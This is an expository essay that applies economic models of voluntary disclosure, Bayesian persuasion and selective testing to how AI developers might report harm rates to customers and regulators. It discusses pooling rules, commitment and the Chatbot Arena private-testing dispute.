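For an AI developer, the opponent could be a rival that copies its safety methods once they have clearly worked, or a regulator that makes a low rate compulsory once someone has achieved it. Suppose the opponent acts if it expects a harm rate of 2% or less, and this hurts the developer as much as six extra points of expected harm. The developer then hides rates up to 2% and rates above some cut-off t. At t it is indifferent between publishing and silence, so t must be the average of all hidden rates:

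t = [2 × 1 + (10 − t) × (10 + t)/2] ÷ [2 + (10 − t)]

The solution is t = 5.7, so the developer publishes only rates between 2% and 5.7%. A silent developer appears to have a rate of 5.7%, and the opponent leaves it alone. A developer with a rate of 1% stays silent because publishing would leave it as badly off as appearing to have a rate of 7%.

Developers with the best results can hide them only if developers with bad results also stay silent. If only developers below 2% stayed silent, the opponent would infer that any silent developer was below 2% and would act. When the worst developers stay silent too, the opponent can no longer make that inference, and customers think the worst developers are safer than they would if only those developers were silent.

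This works only if the opponent is very threatening. In the example, the developer must lose at least 5.7 points from the opponent's action, more than the difference between a perfect model and an average one. If it would lose six points, there is also an equilibrium in which the developer publishes its best results and hides only those from 1.4% to 2% and above 7.4%. Suijs notes that Wagenhofer's partial disclosure equilibria don't often exist.

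This explanation assumes more ordinary motives than the fixed-target explanation does. The developer wants every customer to expect the lowest possible harm rate, and hides its best results only because someone other than its customers also reads what it publishes.

### Other reasons to hide good news

Competition for a single investor can also lead a firm to withhold a good result. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing* (Suijs 2001), two firms want money from one investor, who can also put it elsewhere. Each firm knows its own return but not whether it is the higher or the lower of two possible returns in its industry. The investor does know how the industry is doing.

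If returns are high, the investor will put everything into the two firms anyway. A firm that discloses then risks turning out to be the weaker one and losing its share. If returns are low, the investor might avoid the industry, so disclosure is worth the risk. The firms may therefore disclose low returns and withhold high ones, although full disclosure is again an equilibrium.

By analogy, a developer with a harm rate of 1% might stay silent if it expected the customer to buy from either it or its rival anyway, and feared that the rival's rate was 0.5%. This explains why a developer might hide good results, but not why it would also hide bad ones and publish only a middle band.

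The number of choices the customer has also matters. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) studies a sender who is known to be informed and always wants to look better, but whose audience has only a few possible actions. In the paper's example, a buyer can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on, and the seller earns half as much from the product alone as from the full bundle.

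In terms of harm rates, imagine a hospital that rejects a model if it expects more than 5%, uses it for office work if it expects between 2.5% and 5%, and also uses it with patients if it expects 2.5% or less. The developer's best equilibrium is then:

| True harm rate | What the developer reports | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 3.1%, or 6.9% to 7.5% | that its rate is in one of these two ranges | uses the model for everything |
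| 3.1% to 6.9% | that its rate is in this range | uses it for office work |
| 7.5% to 10% | that its rate is in this range | rejects it |

The rates in the first row average 2.5% and those in the second average 5%, so the hospital is just willing to award the full contract in the first case and the smaller one in the second. The developer wins each contract 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% under full disclosure. A developer at 5% would prefer to be in the first group but can't truthfully make that group's statement, and it would gain nothing by publishing its exact rate.

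In this example, the developer separates a middle range from the results on both sides, which it pools together, but it doesn't publish the middle results exactly. It also needs an unusual certificate that covers two separate ranges. It couldn't use silence instead, because a developer at 9% could stay silent too. The example is therefore better evidence that pooling very different results can be profitable than that a developer is likely to do it.

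### Models in which only the extremes come out

Other models predict that developers hide only a middle band, even without a fast-moving target. When Suijs adds a fixed cost of publishing to Wagenhofer's model, full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm may hide only its mediocre results. Suppose that publishing lowers a developer's payoff by one point, that being attacked lowers it by five, and that an opponent attacks any developer it expects to have a rate of 8% or less. In one equilibrium, developers hide only rates between 6% and 8%. The opponent expects a silent developer to have a rate of 7%, so it attacks. Developers below 6% publish to impress customers, and those above 8% publish to show the opponent that they are no threat.

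Gao and Lu (2024), in *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure*, derive a similar pattern from a different motive. An investor finds initial evidence about a company, and perhaps further evidence that helps to interpret it. Before publishing, the investor can bet on the share price rising or falling, so any large movement is profitable. The investor always publishes the initial evidence, but adds the further evidence only when it moves the price far enough. The investor hides moderate further evidence because it would only cancel part of the first reaction.

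An AI developer normally gains from good news about its own model, so this theory fits outsiders better. A short seller or a journalist who has tested a model may want a dramatic result in either direction and have little use for an ordinary one. If a developer hides its extreme results while outsiders publish theirs, readers will get very different impressions from the two sources.

Gao and Lu also describe a 2012 model by Beyer and Guttman in which managers can signal the quality of their firm by investing too much. This makes disclosure costly, especially for firms of middling quality, which sometimes stay silent as a result.

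### Models made for AI developers

As of December 2026, no published model appears to derive a middle band for an AI developer's harm rate. The closest is Ding's, which builds on Wagenhofer's idea of two audiences. In Ding's model, an AI laboratory may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. More advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often.

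Because laboratories can choose whether to publish, the rival infers less progress from a warning than it would if every laboratory had to publish. Rewarding laboratories for warnings leads them to issue more, but can also make the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Using a confidential channel for warnings alongside public channels can reduce that reaction.

The hazard in Ding's model is either present or absent, so there are no intermediate values to publish, and the laboratory can prove only that the hazard is present. The model supports one part of the middle-band argument for AI, which is that a rival's reaction can make a technically successful developer keep quiet. It doesn't show that the developer would hide its lowest harm rates, because the sensitive information is its progress in capabilities.

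*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* also describes two competing AI laboratories with private evidence of risk. Each decides whether to share its evidence and whether to start a costly safety project. A laboratory that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe can lose its rival's trust, and a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify it independently. This kind of selective disclosure exaggerates danger, whereas a developer that publishes only a middle band hides both its most alarming and its most reassuring results.

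## When would a developer commit in advance to reporting only a middle band?

In the models so far, the developer decides what to publish after seeing its harm rate. If it instead commits to a reporting rule before the test, it can accept fewer customers after some results in return for more after others. Even if it always wants to look as safe as possible, its best rule may be to publish harm rates in a middle band exactly and report those above or below the band only vaguely.

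### Persuading an audience that knows the rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the standard model of this choice. A sender publicly chooses a reporting rule, the result comes in, and the sender reports it as the rule requires. The receiver knows the rule, draws the correct conclusion from the report and acts on it. ("Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.)

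In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the 30 guilty defendants after a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates all the guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, knowing that half are innocent but not which ones.

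A hospital that accepts a model if its expected harm rate is at most 4% is in the judge's position. Without a report, it expects 5% and rejects the model. If the developer always published the exact rate, the hospital would accept 40% of the time. If the developer commits to reporting only whether the rate is below 8%, the hospital expects 4% when told that it is, so it accepts 80% of the time.

With only one customer, the developer's best rule is a simple pass mark. Reporting only a middle band can be best only when there are many customers who differ in how much harm they will accept.

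### When pooling wins more customers

A customer's tolerance is the highest expected harm rate at which it still accepts the model. Suppose hardly any customers have a tolerance near 0%, 2% is the most common tolerance, and higher ones become steadily rarer until nobody has a tolerance of 8%. About 8% of all customers have tolerances between 8% and 10%. These become more common towards 10%, where they are a third as common as tolerances of 2%. These invented numbers produce the following curve.

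| Expected harm rate | Share of customers who accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 94% |
| 2% | 77% |
| 3% | 56% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 7% | 10% |
| 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 0% |

Between 0% and 2%, the share of customers who accept falls increasingly fast, so the curve is concave, meaning that it lies above a straight line between any two of its points. The developer therefore gains by pooling results in this range, which means giving them the same message. If it publishes rates of 0% and 2% separately, it wins 100% of customers in one case and 77% in the other, or 88% on average. If it pools them, customers expect a rate of 1% and 94% accept.

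Between 2% and 8%, the share falls more and more slowly, so the curve is convex and lies below any straight line joining two of its points in that range. A developer that publishes 3% and 7% separately wins 33% of customers on average. If it pools them, customers expect 5% and it wins only 25%. Above 8%, the curve is concave again.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender should disclose everything if the whole curve is convex and nothing if it is concave. If the curve is a straight line, as in most of the earlier calculations, every rule does equally well and commitment has no value. In *Optimal information disclosure*, Kolotilin (2018) works out when a sender should publish only a middle range, for audiences that care only about the expected value.

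The order of the curve's convex and concave parts determines which results the developer pools. In the table below, the curve runs left to right from the worst harm rate to the best.

| Customers' tolerances | Shape of the curve, from 10% to 0% | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster in the middle | convex, then concave | publish bad results exactly and pool the good ones |
| Most common at the two ends | concave, then convex | publish good results exactly and pool the bad ones |
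| A strict cluster, a gap, then a relaxed group | concave, convex, concave | publish a middle band exactly and pool each end separately |

These are the usual patterns, but a pooled range can grow until the developer reports no exact results. For example, if the convex middle part is short, the two pooled ranges can meet, and the developer then reports only "lower" or "higher".

Under the rule for a single cluster, developers publish bad results and hide good ones, the reverse of the cut-off rules in earlier sections. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022), in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, call this upper censorship. They prove that if the curve is convex and then concave, some version of the rule is best for every distribution of results, and that no other shape guarantees this.

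In the example, removing the relaxed group would leave a single cluster around 2%. The developer would then publish every rate above about 3.5% and otherwise say only that the rate is lower. A developer with a perfect score loses some very strict customers, but one with a rate of 3% wins many customers who would have rejected it had they known its exact rate.

Kolotilin and colleagues also find that a sender discloses less to an audience that is easier to satisfy. If the most common tolerance were 3% instead of 2%, with tolerances still clustered between 0% and 8%, the developer would pool every rate below 5%.

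### Finding the edges of the band

The developer should pool some results beyond the concave part of the curve. Including a model with a rate of 2.1% in the good group helps that model and makes the group's average only slightly worse. The band begins at the point where the harm to the group starts to outweigh this gain.

Let A(x) be the share of customers who accept when they expect a rate of x%. In the example:

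- from 0% to 2%, A(x) = 1 − 3x²/52
- from 2% to 8%, A(x) = 1/13 + (8 − x)²/52
- from 8% to 10%, A(x) = 1/13 − (x − 8)²/52

If the developer pools all rates from 0% to a%, customers who hear "lower" expect the average, m = a/2. Kolotilin's condition for the edge is that the straight line touching the curve at m must meet the curve again at a:

A(a) = A(m) + A′(m) × (a − m)

Here A′(m) is the slope of the curve at m. Substituting the formulas gives 13a² − 64a + 64 = 0, and the solution in the relevant range is a = 3.53. Customers who hear "lower" therefore expect 1.76%, and 82.1% of them accept.

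At this edge, the gain and the loss are equal. If a developer with a rate of 3.53% published that rate, 46.2% of customers would accept, so the developer gains another 35.9% of customers by joining the good group. But its rate is 1.76 points worse than the group's average, and around that average each extra point loses 20.35% of customers. The total loss across the group is 1.76 × 20.35 = 35.9%.

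The same condition determines the upper edge, b. The average of the pooled bad results is (10 + b)/2, and the equation becomes 7b² − 108b + 412 = 0, which gives b = 6.91. Customers who hear "higher" expect 8.45%, and 7.3% of them accept. The best rule is therefore to publish rates between about 3.5% and 6.9% exactly and otherwise say only "lower" or "higher". Each of the three groups contains about a third of all possible results.

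Replacing the curve below 3.53% and above 6.91% with the two touching lines shows that no other rule does better than the middle band. The new curve is convex, so a developer facing it would publish everything. Pooling makes no difference on the straight parts, so full publication on the new curve wins exactly as many customers as the middle band does on the old one. No rule can win more than this number on the old curve, because the new curve is never lower than the old one.

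*The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (Dworczak and Martini, 2019) turned this kind of check into a general method. It treats the sender as a shopper who buys beliefs at market prices, and the new curve gives those prices. *The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) extends the method to audiences that care about several averages, such as a harm rate and a refusal rate.

The best rule can have infinitely many pooled groups, as in an example about product recommendations in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026).

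### How much the rule is worth

With harm rates equally likely to lie anywhere from 0% to 10%, the developer wins the following shares of the audience on average.

| Reporting rule | Average share of customers won |
|---|---|
| No report | 25.0% |
| Only whether the rate is below 5% | 37.0% |
| Every rate exactly | 37.9% |
| "Lower" below 3.5%, every other rate exactly | 39.1% |
| Exact rates from 3.5% to 6.9%, otherwise "lower" or "higher" | 39.5% |

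Reporting only a middle band wins the developer just 15 more customers in every thousand than full reporting does. About 12 of them come from pooling the good results and about 3 from pooling the bad ones. A pass mark doubled the developer's success with the single hospital, but here it does worse than full reporting, even at the best threshold, 5%.

This small gain would disappear if a tenth of customers took every vague report at its worst, reading "lower" as 3.5% and "higher" as 10%, and had the same tolerances as everyone else. Writing and explaining an unusual reporting rule could also cost more than it brings in.

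Customers also lose from the rule. The 18% with tolerances below 1.76% reject every model because a "lower" report isn't good enough for them, although they would accept the safest models under full reporting. Another 36%, with tolerances between 1.76% and 3.53%, accept every model with a "lower" report, including some they would reject if they knew the exact rate.

*Optimal Information Disclosure* (Kolotilin 2011), an early version of the 2018 paper, describes the developer's problem as a trade-off between quantity and quality. If a school gives good grades more freely, more students get an attractive transcript, but each good grade impresses fewer employers. Similarly, a developer that reports a wider range of results as "lower" can use the word more often but persuades fewer customers each time.

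### When the audience has information of its own

So far, we have assumed that customers differ in what they will tolerate but not in what they know. A hospital, however, might learn more by running a small pilot before it decides. *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2019) shows that when customers have their own information, the sender (here, the developer) may want to give very good and very bad results the same message.

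The original example concerns an online shop and a customer with private information about a product, but it applies directly to harm rates. Suppose a hospital accepts a model if its expected harm rate is at most 2.5%. The hospital runs a pilot, which always goes well at a harm rate of 0%, nine times in ten at 1%, half the time at 5% and never at 10%. The developer knows all this but doesn't see how the pilot went.

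Without a pilot, the developer would report only whether its rate was below 5%, and the hospital would accept half the time. With the pilot, solving Guo and Shmaya's equations gives this rule:

| True harm rate | What the developer reports | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% to 3.4% | "solid" | accepts, however the pilot went |
| 0% to 1.2%, or 3.4% to 5.5% | "very good or fairly poor" | accepts only if the pilot went well |
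| above 5.5% | "poor" | rejects |

The hospital accepts about 45% of the time, against 25% if the developer always published the exact rate.

The safest models need less help from the developer because their pilots nearly always go well. As Guo and Shmaya put it, the shop "lets its best products sell themselves". Grouping these models with the fairly poor ones makes that group attractive enough for a hospital whose pilot went well. Leaving them out of the "solid" group does little damage, because a hospital whose pilot went badly already thinks the model is unlikely to be excellent.

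If the audience's own information is not accurate enough, the best rule is again a single pass mark. Even when the two extremes share a message, the developer reports only that a middle result is in the middle, not its exact value. With Kolotilin's middle band, by contrast, the developer publishes exact figures in the middle and uses a separate message for each extreme.

Economists already had another explanation, countersignalling, for why the best and the worst sometimes behave alike. For example, very able students might skip a qualification to set themselves apart from middling students who need it. Each student chooses what suits them, whereas in Guo and Shmaya's model one sender plans for all possible results, and the pattern comes from the receiver's private information. Guo and Shmaya also cite Mayzlin and Shin's work on advertising, in which advertisements for medium-quality products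 list specific features while those for very good and very bad products do not. A buyer who sees no features listed looks for more information, and is likely to find something favourable if the product is very good.

A better-informed audience isn't always better off, because the sender adapts its rule. In Kolotilin's example, a fifth of students are strong, and an employer interviews each candidate and hires anyone it thinks is at least 50% likely to be strong. If interviews are right less than about 71% of the time, the school gives good grades sparingly enough to convince even an employer whose interview went badly, so an employer whose interview went well benefits from hiring. If interviews are more accurate, the school gives good grades more freely, convincing only employers whose interviews went well, and the employer's average benefit from hiring drops to zero.

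By analogy, a hospital with a more reliable pilot could be worse off if the developer responded with vaguer reports. This requires that the developer know how reliable the pilot is and be able to redesign its reporting rule in response.

### Keeping to the rule after seeing the number

Suppose a developer has committed to reporting only the middle band and then measures a harm rate of 1%. The rule allows it to say only "lower", which wins 82% of customers, while publishing the exact figure would win 94%. Every developer with a rate below 1.76% is tempted to publish it, and so is every developer with a rate between 6.91% and 8.45%, because the exact rate would look better than "higher". These two ranges make up about a third of all possible results.

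If customers can verify the figures and expect the developer to give in, the rule unravels. Kolotilin notes that full disclosure is then the only stable outcome when the sender always wants the receiver to accept. The developer is left with 37.9% of customers. (The bands in the previous section survived without commitment because the developer had a reason not to look too safe.)

If customers can't verify the figures, as with a test on secret prompts, the developer would always claim the best possible result, so nobody would believe any report and the developer would win only 25%. A binding promise to report truthfully would make its reports believable and raise this to 37.9%. Choosing the best rule for what to hide would add only 1.5 points more.

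Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest several ways a sender's commitment can be credible. Sometimes the law imposes it, as when American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused. Organisations also bind themselves through contracts, and medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. An AI developer could hire an outside tester, publish the contract before the test, and have the tester release the exact rate only if it falls within the band.

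The developer could even keep the right to withhold the tester's report, as long as it learned only what the report contained. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same as under full commitment if the receiver knows which test the sender chose and can verify what the sender discloses. If the tester tells the developer only "lower", an exact rate or "higher", customers will read silence as "higher", so the developer has no reason to stay silent. This does not hold if the developer can also run tests in private.

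A developer could also decide in advance who may test the model. In an application to the media, Kolotilin and colleagues imagine news outlets that each praise a government only if its performance meets the outlet's own standard. The government decides which outlets to ban before anyone knows how well it has performed. By analogy, a developer could give access only to evaluators with pass marks between 3.5% and 6.9%. The pattern of passes and failures would reveal any rate within that band, while passing every test would show only that the model's rate was below 3.5%, and failing every test only that it was above 6.9%.

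Reputation is a weaker guarantee than formal commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) cites work by Best and Quigley on when a concern for reputation can replace formal commitment. It also discusses schools, which grade so many students that employers know roughly how ability is spread among them. Employers would therefore notice if a school gave too many top grades. An AI developer releases only a few major models a year, so customers would take much longer to notice that it was departing from its reporting rule.

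A rule is also easier to trust if following it never hurts the sender. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studies rules that never require a report that leaves the sender worse off than no report at all. In the paper's example, a credit agency wants a lender to approve loans. Half of all borrowers will repay, and without a report the lender makes each of them a small loan. The agency does best on average by revealing who will repay, because the lender gives those borrowers huge loans. But whenever the agency reports a bad borrower, it loses the small loan that borrower would have received, so the lender may doubt that the agency will report bad borrowers.

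The middle band fails this test. With no report, customers expect a rate of 5% and a quarter of them accept, so every developer with a rate above 5% would rather say nothing and have customers infer nothing from its silence. Any informative rule has the same problem in this example, because reports that lead customers to expect less than 5% must be balanced by others that lead them to expect more.

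The 8% pass mark for the single hospital works much better. The hospital rejects the model if it gets no report, so a developer with a rate of 9% loses nothing by admitting that it failed. A developer with a rate of 1% has no reason to publish the exact figure, because the hospital already accepts its model for passing.

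## What changes when the developer also chooses which tests to run and report?

In the models so far, the developer has one number and decides how much of it to release. In practice, a developer can produce many numbers by repeating a test on new prompts, testing several versions of a model, measuring the model before or after adding safeguards, or changing the definition of a harmful answer. It can then mislead its audience by publishing only the result it likes best, even if it reports that result exactly.

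### Publishing the lowest of several results

Suppose a model's true harm rate is 4% and the developer runs ten independent tests of 500 prompts each. A test finds 20 harmful answers on average, but chance typically moves the count by four or five either way. The lowest of the ten counts averages about 13.5, a harm rate of 2.7%. If the developer publishes only that result, the model's harm rate looks about a third lower than it is, and an auditor who checks the published test will find nothing wrong with it.

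| Tests the developer ran | Average lowest result, if the true rate is 4% | True rate that a lowest result of 2.7% suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 4.7% |

An audience that knows how many tests the developer ran can correct for the selection, as the last column shows. It may even learn more than it would from a single test. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, prove that when errors follow a bell curve, the best of a known number of results is more informative than one result picked at random, because the best of many results varies less across repeated rounds of testing than a single result does. In the example, a corrected estimate based on the lowest of ten results is typically off by about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a single test. Publishing all ten results would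 reduce the error to less than 0.3.

However, if tests occasionally give extremely flattering results, as with exponential noise, the best of several results gives the audience less information than a randomly chosen one. Small tests cause a different problem. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 4% and the developer runs ten tests of 50 prompts each, there is a 75% chance that at least one test will produce no harmful answers. The developer can then publish 0%, which is compatible with a wide range of true rates even if the audience knows about all ten tests.

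An audience that doesn't know how many tests were run can't make the correction, because a published 2.7% could mean a true rate of 2.7% or 4.7%. Treating every figure as the lowest of ten doesn't solve this, because a developer that ran one test and published 4% would then appear to have a true rate of 5.5%. It would have to run ten tests as well to avoid looking worse than it is. An earlier version of the paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), describes this as a rat race in which researchers spend resources on extra results that their audience has already discounted, and some would be better off if they could promise not to collect them.

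An audience that doesn't know how many tests the developer ran usually makes worse decisions than one that does, but it can still do better than if it had seen a single random result. In an example from Di Tillio and colleagues, an evaluator that can't tell whether it is seeing one result or the better of two often does better than with one random result, unless it was strongly inclined to accept from the start. Even an evaluator that doesn't suspect selection can benefit if it was inclined to reject, because flattering results lead it to accept more good candidates as well as more bad ones, which can leave it better off overall.

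Laboratory evidence suggests that people who evaluate selected evidence don't fully correct for the selection. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment based on an earlier model by the same three economists. Participants who selected the evidence behaved as the theory predicted, but those who evaluated it departed from the theory significantly, and the ability to manipulate always benefited the selectors. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studied senders who choose verifiable evidence from a larger pool. Its results were closer to the theory and confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

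Choosing which tests to report can also produce mid-range figures. The developer in the earlier example wants its audience to expect a harm rate of 4%. If it runs ten tests, its lowest result averages 4% when the true rate is 5.5%, and its highest averages 4% when the true rate is 2.8%. When the true rate is between those two, it can usually find a result close to 4% to publish. A reader who sees many published rates near 4% therefore can't tell whether developers are hiding results outside a middle band or choosing tests whose results fall inside it.

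### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented AI case concerns popularity rather than safety. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained.

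To show that luck alone could raise a developer's best score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error, but a company that picks the best of many scores exploits that error. With a margin of about 20 points either way, as in this experiment, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

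The size of the effect is disputed. Simulations by Singh and colleagues produced gains of 50 to 100 points, but Arena objects that these results depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The estimates differ partly because more votes make each score more precise, so developers gain less from picking a lucky result.

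Different versions of a model can also differ in quality. When the researchers submitted two versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. Similarly, a developer that builds ten versions and releases the safest has done something useful. But the winning version's score still overstates its safety, because chance probably also raised the score.

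A fresh test removes the effect of luck. If the developer in the running example retests its chosen model on 500 new prompts and publishes the result whatever it is, the published rate averages 4% again. Arena does something similar. Its policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions privately, but marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to go further and publish every score permanently, including those of versions that a company never releases.

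### Private tests after a public one

A developer that hires an outside tester and publishes the contract in advance has committed to reporting one test, but it may still run others privately. The same happens with medicines, where a company must register some trials but can run more after approval. Legal duties to report don't fully solve the problem. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a study of 4,209 trials that had to submit results to the American drug regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only about 41% did so within the one-year limit.

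In Dai and colleagues' model, a sender publicly commits to one test, and everyone sees the result. The sender may then run more tests privately, up to a limit that only it knows, and publish whichever results it likes. The audience doesn't see the unpublished results or know how many there are.

Suppose a quarter of all models are safe. A hospital rejects a model if it thinks the chance that the model is safe is below one third. It uses the model for office work if the chance is between one third and two thirds, and for everything if the chance is higher. The office contract is worth $2 million to the developer and the full contract $3 million.

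With full commitment, the developer's best test passes every safe model and two thirds of the unsafe ones. Of 100 models, 25 safe and 50 unsafe ones pass. A model that passes has exactly a one-in-three chance of being safe, so the hospital uses all 75 for office work, and the developer earns $150 million. A test that revealed which models are safe would bring in only $75 million, from 25 full contracts.

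Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer can run one more test privately. If the hospital keeps accepting models that have passed only the public test, any developer that can run a second test will choose one that reveals whether its model is safe. If the model is safe, the developer will publish the result and win the full contract. Otherwise it will say nothing and keep the office contract. On average, 12.5 of the 25 safe models will no longer be among those with only a public pass, so just 12.5 of the remaining 62.5, or 20%, will be safe, and the hospital should reject them all. The original outcome therefore can't last, and Dai and colleagues show that in a case like this the developer earns less than its commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

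More generally, the sender loses at least part of the benefit of commitment in every equilibrium if both of these conditions hold:

- The audience is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run.
- After the test that would be best under full commitment, the sender could still gain by running another and publishing only a favourable result.

The first condition matters because a developer can prove that it is hiding nothing if others know how many tests it can run. If the hospital knows that the developer can run exactly three more tests, the developer can use up that capacity on three tests that every model passes and publish all the results. When the limit is unknown, no number of published tests can prove that there are no hidden ones. The condition seems likely to hold for AI developers, since outsiders rarely know how many automated tests a company can run.

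But uncertainty between a few possible limits isn't always enough, so the general proof uses many limits, each reasonably likely. A developer that can run one more test than another can copy the other's strategy, then run a test that reveals the truth and publish the result only if it helps. If developers could still earn close to the commitment payoff, each extra test would have to add at least a fixed amount to the developer's payoff. With enough possible limits, a developer with many tests would then earn more than the largest contract is worth, which is impossible. If the audience is nearly certain of the limit, there is an equilibrium in which the developer does almost as well as under commitment.

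The second condition isn't met for a simple pass mark, such as the earlier 8% mark for a single hospital, because no developer gains by revealing more than whether it passed. Private testing therefore doesn't undermine that rule, but it can undermine the middle band, because developers with the best results would want to prove their exact rates.

Still, the developer has little to lose there, because it can always commit to a public test that reveals everything. Private testing can therefore never leave it worse off than full disclosure. If this also holds in the example with many customers, the developer could lose at most the 15 customers per thousand that it gained by reporting only a middle band.

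The audience may even benefit from its suspicion. When there is no upper limit on the number of private tests, Dai and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything at the start, because the audience takes any vaguer evidence as a sign of a hidden bad result and no further evidence can change its mind.

### How a developer can persuade without any commitment

Arieli and Stewart (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. In their model, the sender makes no commitments, runs all its tests privately and publishes whichever results it likes. The audience doesn't know how many tests the sender could run. Even so, there is often an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as it would under full commitment.

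In their main example, put in terms of AI models, half of all models are safe, and a hospital accepts a model only if it is at least 75% sure that the model is safe. With commitment, the developer's best test would pass every safe model and a third of the unsafe ones. Of 100 models, the hospital would accept about 67, of which 50 would be safe.

Suppose the developer cannot commit, and can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. In equilibrium it uses a stricter test, which passes every safe model but only a fifth of the unsafe ones. It repeats the test as often as it can and publishes a single pass if it gets one. With repeated attempts, an unsafe model has a one in three chance of passing at least once. The hospital therefore accepts 67 models, as before, and is again right about 75% of them.

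The hospital doesn't know how many attempts a particular developer made, but it knows how common each number of attempts is, so it can correct for repetition on average. A real audience may not know even that. The developer must use a test strict enough to remain convincing after repetition. It can't gain by switching to an easier test, because the hospital rejects any model with evidence from an unexpected test.

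Arieli and Stewart need two assumptions for this result. First, the sender must always be able to run at least one test. Second, the audience must be able to respond to unexpected evidence in a way that the sender never prefers to the responses it would get under commitment. For a developer that only wants to sell its model, rejection is such a response.

In the example, even a small chance that the developer can't run any test rules out the commitment outcome. The hospital must reject developers who report nothing, because otherwise those whose models failed would report nothing too. It therefore rejects some safe models that couldn't be tested, whereas under commitment it would have accepted every safe model.

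The two papers reach opposite results mainly because they make different assumptions about what the audience may conclude from unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart's main result allows the audience to conclude anything, so a hospital could threaten to treat a model as unsafe even if the developer unexpectedly proved that it was safe. This threat would keep developers from running tests that reveal the truth. Dai and colleagues require the hospital to believe such a proof. The papers also differ in how the sender chooses tests. In Dai and colleagues' model, it begins with a public test and chooses later ones one at a time, while in Arieli and Stewart's it chooses all its tests at once, in private.

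When Arieli and Stewart add the same requirement, their result still holds if the developer has nothing to gain from a proof, which is essentially the case where Dai and colleagues' second condition fails. The two papers' results therefore agree for a single pass mark but disagree for the hospital with two contracts.

Requiring that a proof be believed is clearly more sensible, but it may not matter much for AI. Arieli and Stewart point out that the requirement changes nothing if no test can completely rule out any possibility, and a finite set of prompts can't completely rule out that a model is unsafe. The other requirements in Dai and colleagues' definition of equilibrium would still apply.

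### Which metrics would a developer tell its evaluator about?

So far, the audience has known what the developer could have measured. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who doesn't know that a useful metric exists. This may be common in AI, since developers often have private benchmarks that outside evaluators lack (Truong, Wang and colleagues, *Strategic Evaluation*).

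In the model, a client pays an agent to do a job, and only the agent knows what the job will cost it. The agent also knows of a metric related to that cost. Before learning the metric's value, it decides whether to tell the client that the metric exists. If it does, the client can check the metric for every job and set prices accordingly, so the agent can't hide individual values. If it doesn't, the client can't infer anything from the agent's silence, because it doesn't know there is anything to disclose, so unravelling never starts.

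Suppose a client hires a contractor to test AI models. Each job is worth $150,000 to the client, and the contractor's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100,000. If the client knows nothing more, its best offer is $75,000, and the contractor accepts the three quarters of jobs that cost less than that.

| What the metric shows the client | Client's offer | Contractor's average profit per job | Client's average gain per job |
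|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $75,000 | $28,100 | $56,300 |
| Which jobs cost less than $20,000 | $20,000 for those, $85,000 for others | $23,100 | $68,300 |
| Which jobs cost more than $80,000 | $100,000 for those, $75,000 for others | $30,100 | $66,300 |
| The same, with added noise | $100,000 for marked jobs, $75,000 for others | $31,900 | $57,800 |

The contractor would hide a metric that identifies the cheapest jobs, because the client would pay less for them. It would reveal a metric that identifies the most expensive jobs, because the client would pay enough to get them done. Wang and colleagues prove that both patterns hold under fairly general conditions, provided the job is worth neither too much nor too little to the client.

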